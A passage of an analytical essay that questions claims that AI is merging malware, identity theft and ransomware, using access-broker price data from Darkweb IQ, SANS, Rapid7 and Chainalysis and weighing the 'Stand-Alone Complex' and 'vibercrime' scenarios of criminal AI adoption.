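This is hard to reconcile with Lefkowitz's claim that the barriers between malware, identity and infrastructure have gone. If one system did everything, there would be no separate stages to specialise in. Lefkowitz could reply that specialists can still form one system, as a carmaker's suppliers do. But then convergence would be another name for the supply chain that Europol and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have described, and AI would not be essential to it.

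AI may even be creating more specialists. The marketplace with AI-written profiles sells better information to attackers rather than attacking anyone itself. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* describes a similar trade. Researchers at the security company Flare studied 470 forum posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found sellers who search huge collections of stolen logins for customers. A buyer can ask for accounts at a particular company instead of buying a million passwords and looking through them. These sellers are new intermediaries between the thief and the attacker, and an automated gang would have no use for them.

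Criminals have practical reasons to keep the trades separate. Someone who sells logs takes less risk than someone who extorts a hospital, and may not want the attention a large ransom brings. In their study of criminal forums, Hughes and colleagues also argue that coding is a fairly minor skill in cybercrime. Dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into money are often harder to automate.

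### The falling price of network access

In its midyear report, Flashpoint says AI agents automated break-ins throughout the first half of 2026 and created an oversupply of tools. It says this cut the average price of access to a hacked network by 69%, from $1,427 to $439. This is Flashpoint's most specific evidence that AI is making ransomware easier, and Channel Insider quotes Flashpoint making the same claim.

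But the price fell over three years, from an average of $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. At the start of that period, ChatGPT was a few months old and criminals had no AI agents capable of breaking into networks. Both figures come from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company. Chainalysis published them on 26 February 2026, so agents that criminals released in April, May or June can't have lowered the price to $439.

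Most of the fall also came before the period Flashpoint describes. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average price of about $671 for 2025. If that figure belongs to the same series, about three-quarters of the fall had happened by then.

Darkweb IQ thinks AI-assisted tools played some part, along with more organised ways of obtaining access and the spread of infostealer logs. It says these produced an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning a lot of cheap access that is hard to do much with. Powerful access, such as control of a company's whole network, is still expensive.

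The average price of access can therefore fall sharply without any type of access getting cheaper. Suppose brokers sell ten administrator accounts at $3,000 each and ten ordinary accounts at $300 each. The average price is $1,650. If they later sell ten administrator accounts and ninety ordinary ones at the same prices, the average drops 65%, to $570.

The supply of access doesn't fit Flashpoint's explanation very well either. Darkweb IQ counted 1,127 private offers in June 2025 but 675 in January 2026, about the same as a year earlier. If AI agents had begun to flood the market around the end of 2025, the number should have been rising sharply. The count excludes public offers, though, and stops in January.

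#### Why other prices rose

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports an average asking price for initial access of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 in its previous study.

| Source and market | Period | Average price of access |
|---|---|---|
| Darkweb IQ | first quarter of 2023 | $1,427 |
| SANS | 2025 | about $671 |
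| Darkweb IQ | first quarter of 2026 | $439 |
| Rapid7, three forums | previous study | $2,726 |
| Rapid7, five forums | second half of 2025 | $113,275 |
| Rapid7, RAMP only | second half of 2025 | almost $6,400 |

The increase of about 4,000% is mostly due to Rapid7 adding two forums, one of which, DarkForums, had far higher asking prices than the rest. Among the forums it already covered, the average rose sixfold on Exploit but halved on BreachForums. A few sellers can also have a large influence, as on RAMP, where two users posted nearly 79% of the offers.

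Rapid7's figures vary too much to prove that access is getting more expensive, and sellers don't always get their asking price. But the figures are a good reason not to treat $439 as the general price of access, let alone as a measure of AI's effect.

The fall in the price of access may not matter much to established gangs. According to Chainalysis, the median ransom payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000. If 28% of victims pay, a gang attacks between three and four companies for each ransom it collects, so saving $988 per company saves about $3,500 per ransom, a small fraction of the payment. Cheaper access probably matters more to beginners, who have little money and may never collect a ransom.

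### The Stand-Alone Complex and vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, one at each end of the range of changes that AI might bring to cybercrime. This framing is more useful than asking whether AI, identity theft and ransomware have converged.

The more extreme scenario, the Stand-Alone Complex, is named after the science fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents develop into a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that lets one person automate most of a gang's work. This would change the entire industry as much as the earlier shift from lone hackers to rented criminal services. People would still have some work to do, because the tools would be unreliable and police and technology companies would keep interfering with them. Rival operators would also compete more fiercely for victims and infected computers.

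In the milder future, vibercrime (named after vibe coding), criminals adopt AI gradually, but the industry keeps much the same structure and makes money in the same ways. Skilled criminals save some time, though they have to check what the AI produces. Beginners find it easier to get started, and many sell poor software they don't understand. A criminal business might eventually need far fewer staff. Flashpoint's August press release uses a similar term, predicting "autonomous 'vibe crime'", but this sounds much more like the Stand-Alone Complex.

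When Hughes and colleagues compared these futures with forum discussions up to the end of 2025, they thought even vibercrime might overstate the change so far. The evidence from 2026 clearly shows a greater change than they saw. Cairn and the agents that stole 600,000 card records did real damage, and one activist using AI broke into 14 organisations in a month.

Vibercrime is still the better description. Criminals mostly use AI to do familiar jobs faster, and they continue to buy logs, rent ransomware and share the proceeds. The main difference from the vibercrime scenario is that skilled people seem to have gained more than beginners, at least in the logs that Cisco Talos studied.

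A few cases look like early examples of the Stand-Alone Complex, especially the extortion campaign of August 2025, in which one person did what might previously have taken a team. But the scenario is about the whole industry, and a few cases are not enough to establish it. If it were coming true, the specialists should be losing business, since a criminal who can use AI to do a gang's work has little reason to pay a broker for access or give a ransomware developer a share of the ransom. Chainalysis found that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about the same as the year before. A steep fall in that income while attacks continued to rise would be much better evidence for Lefkowitz's claim than another surge in posts about AI.
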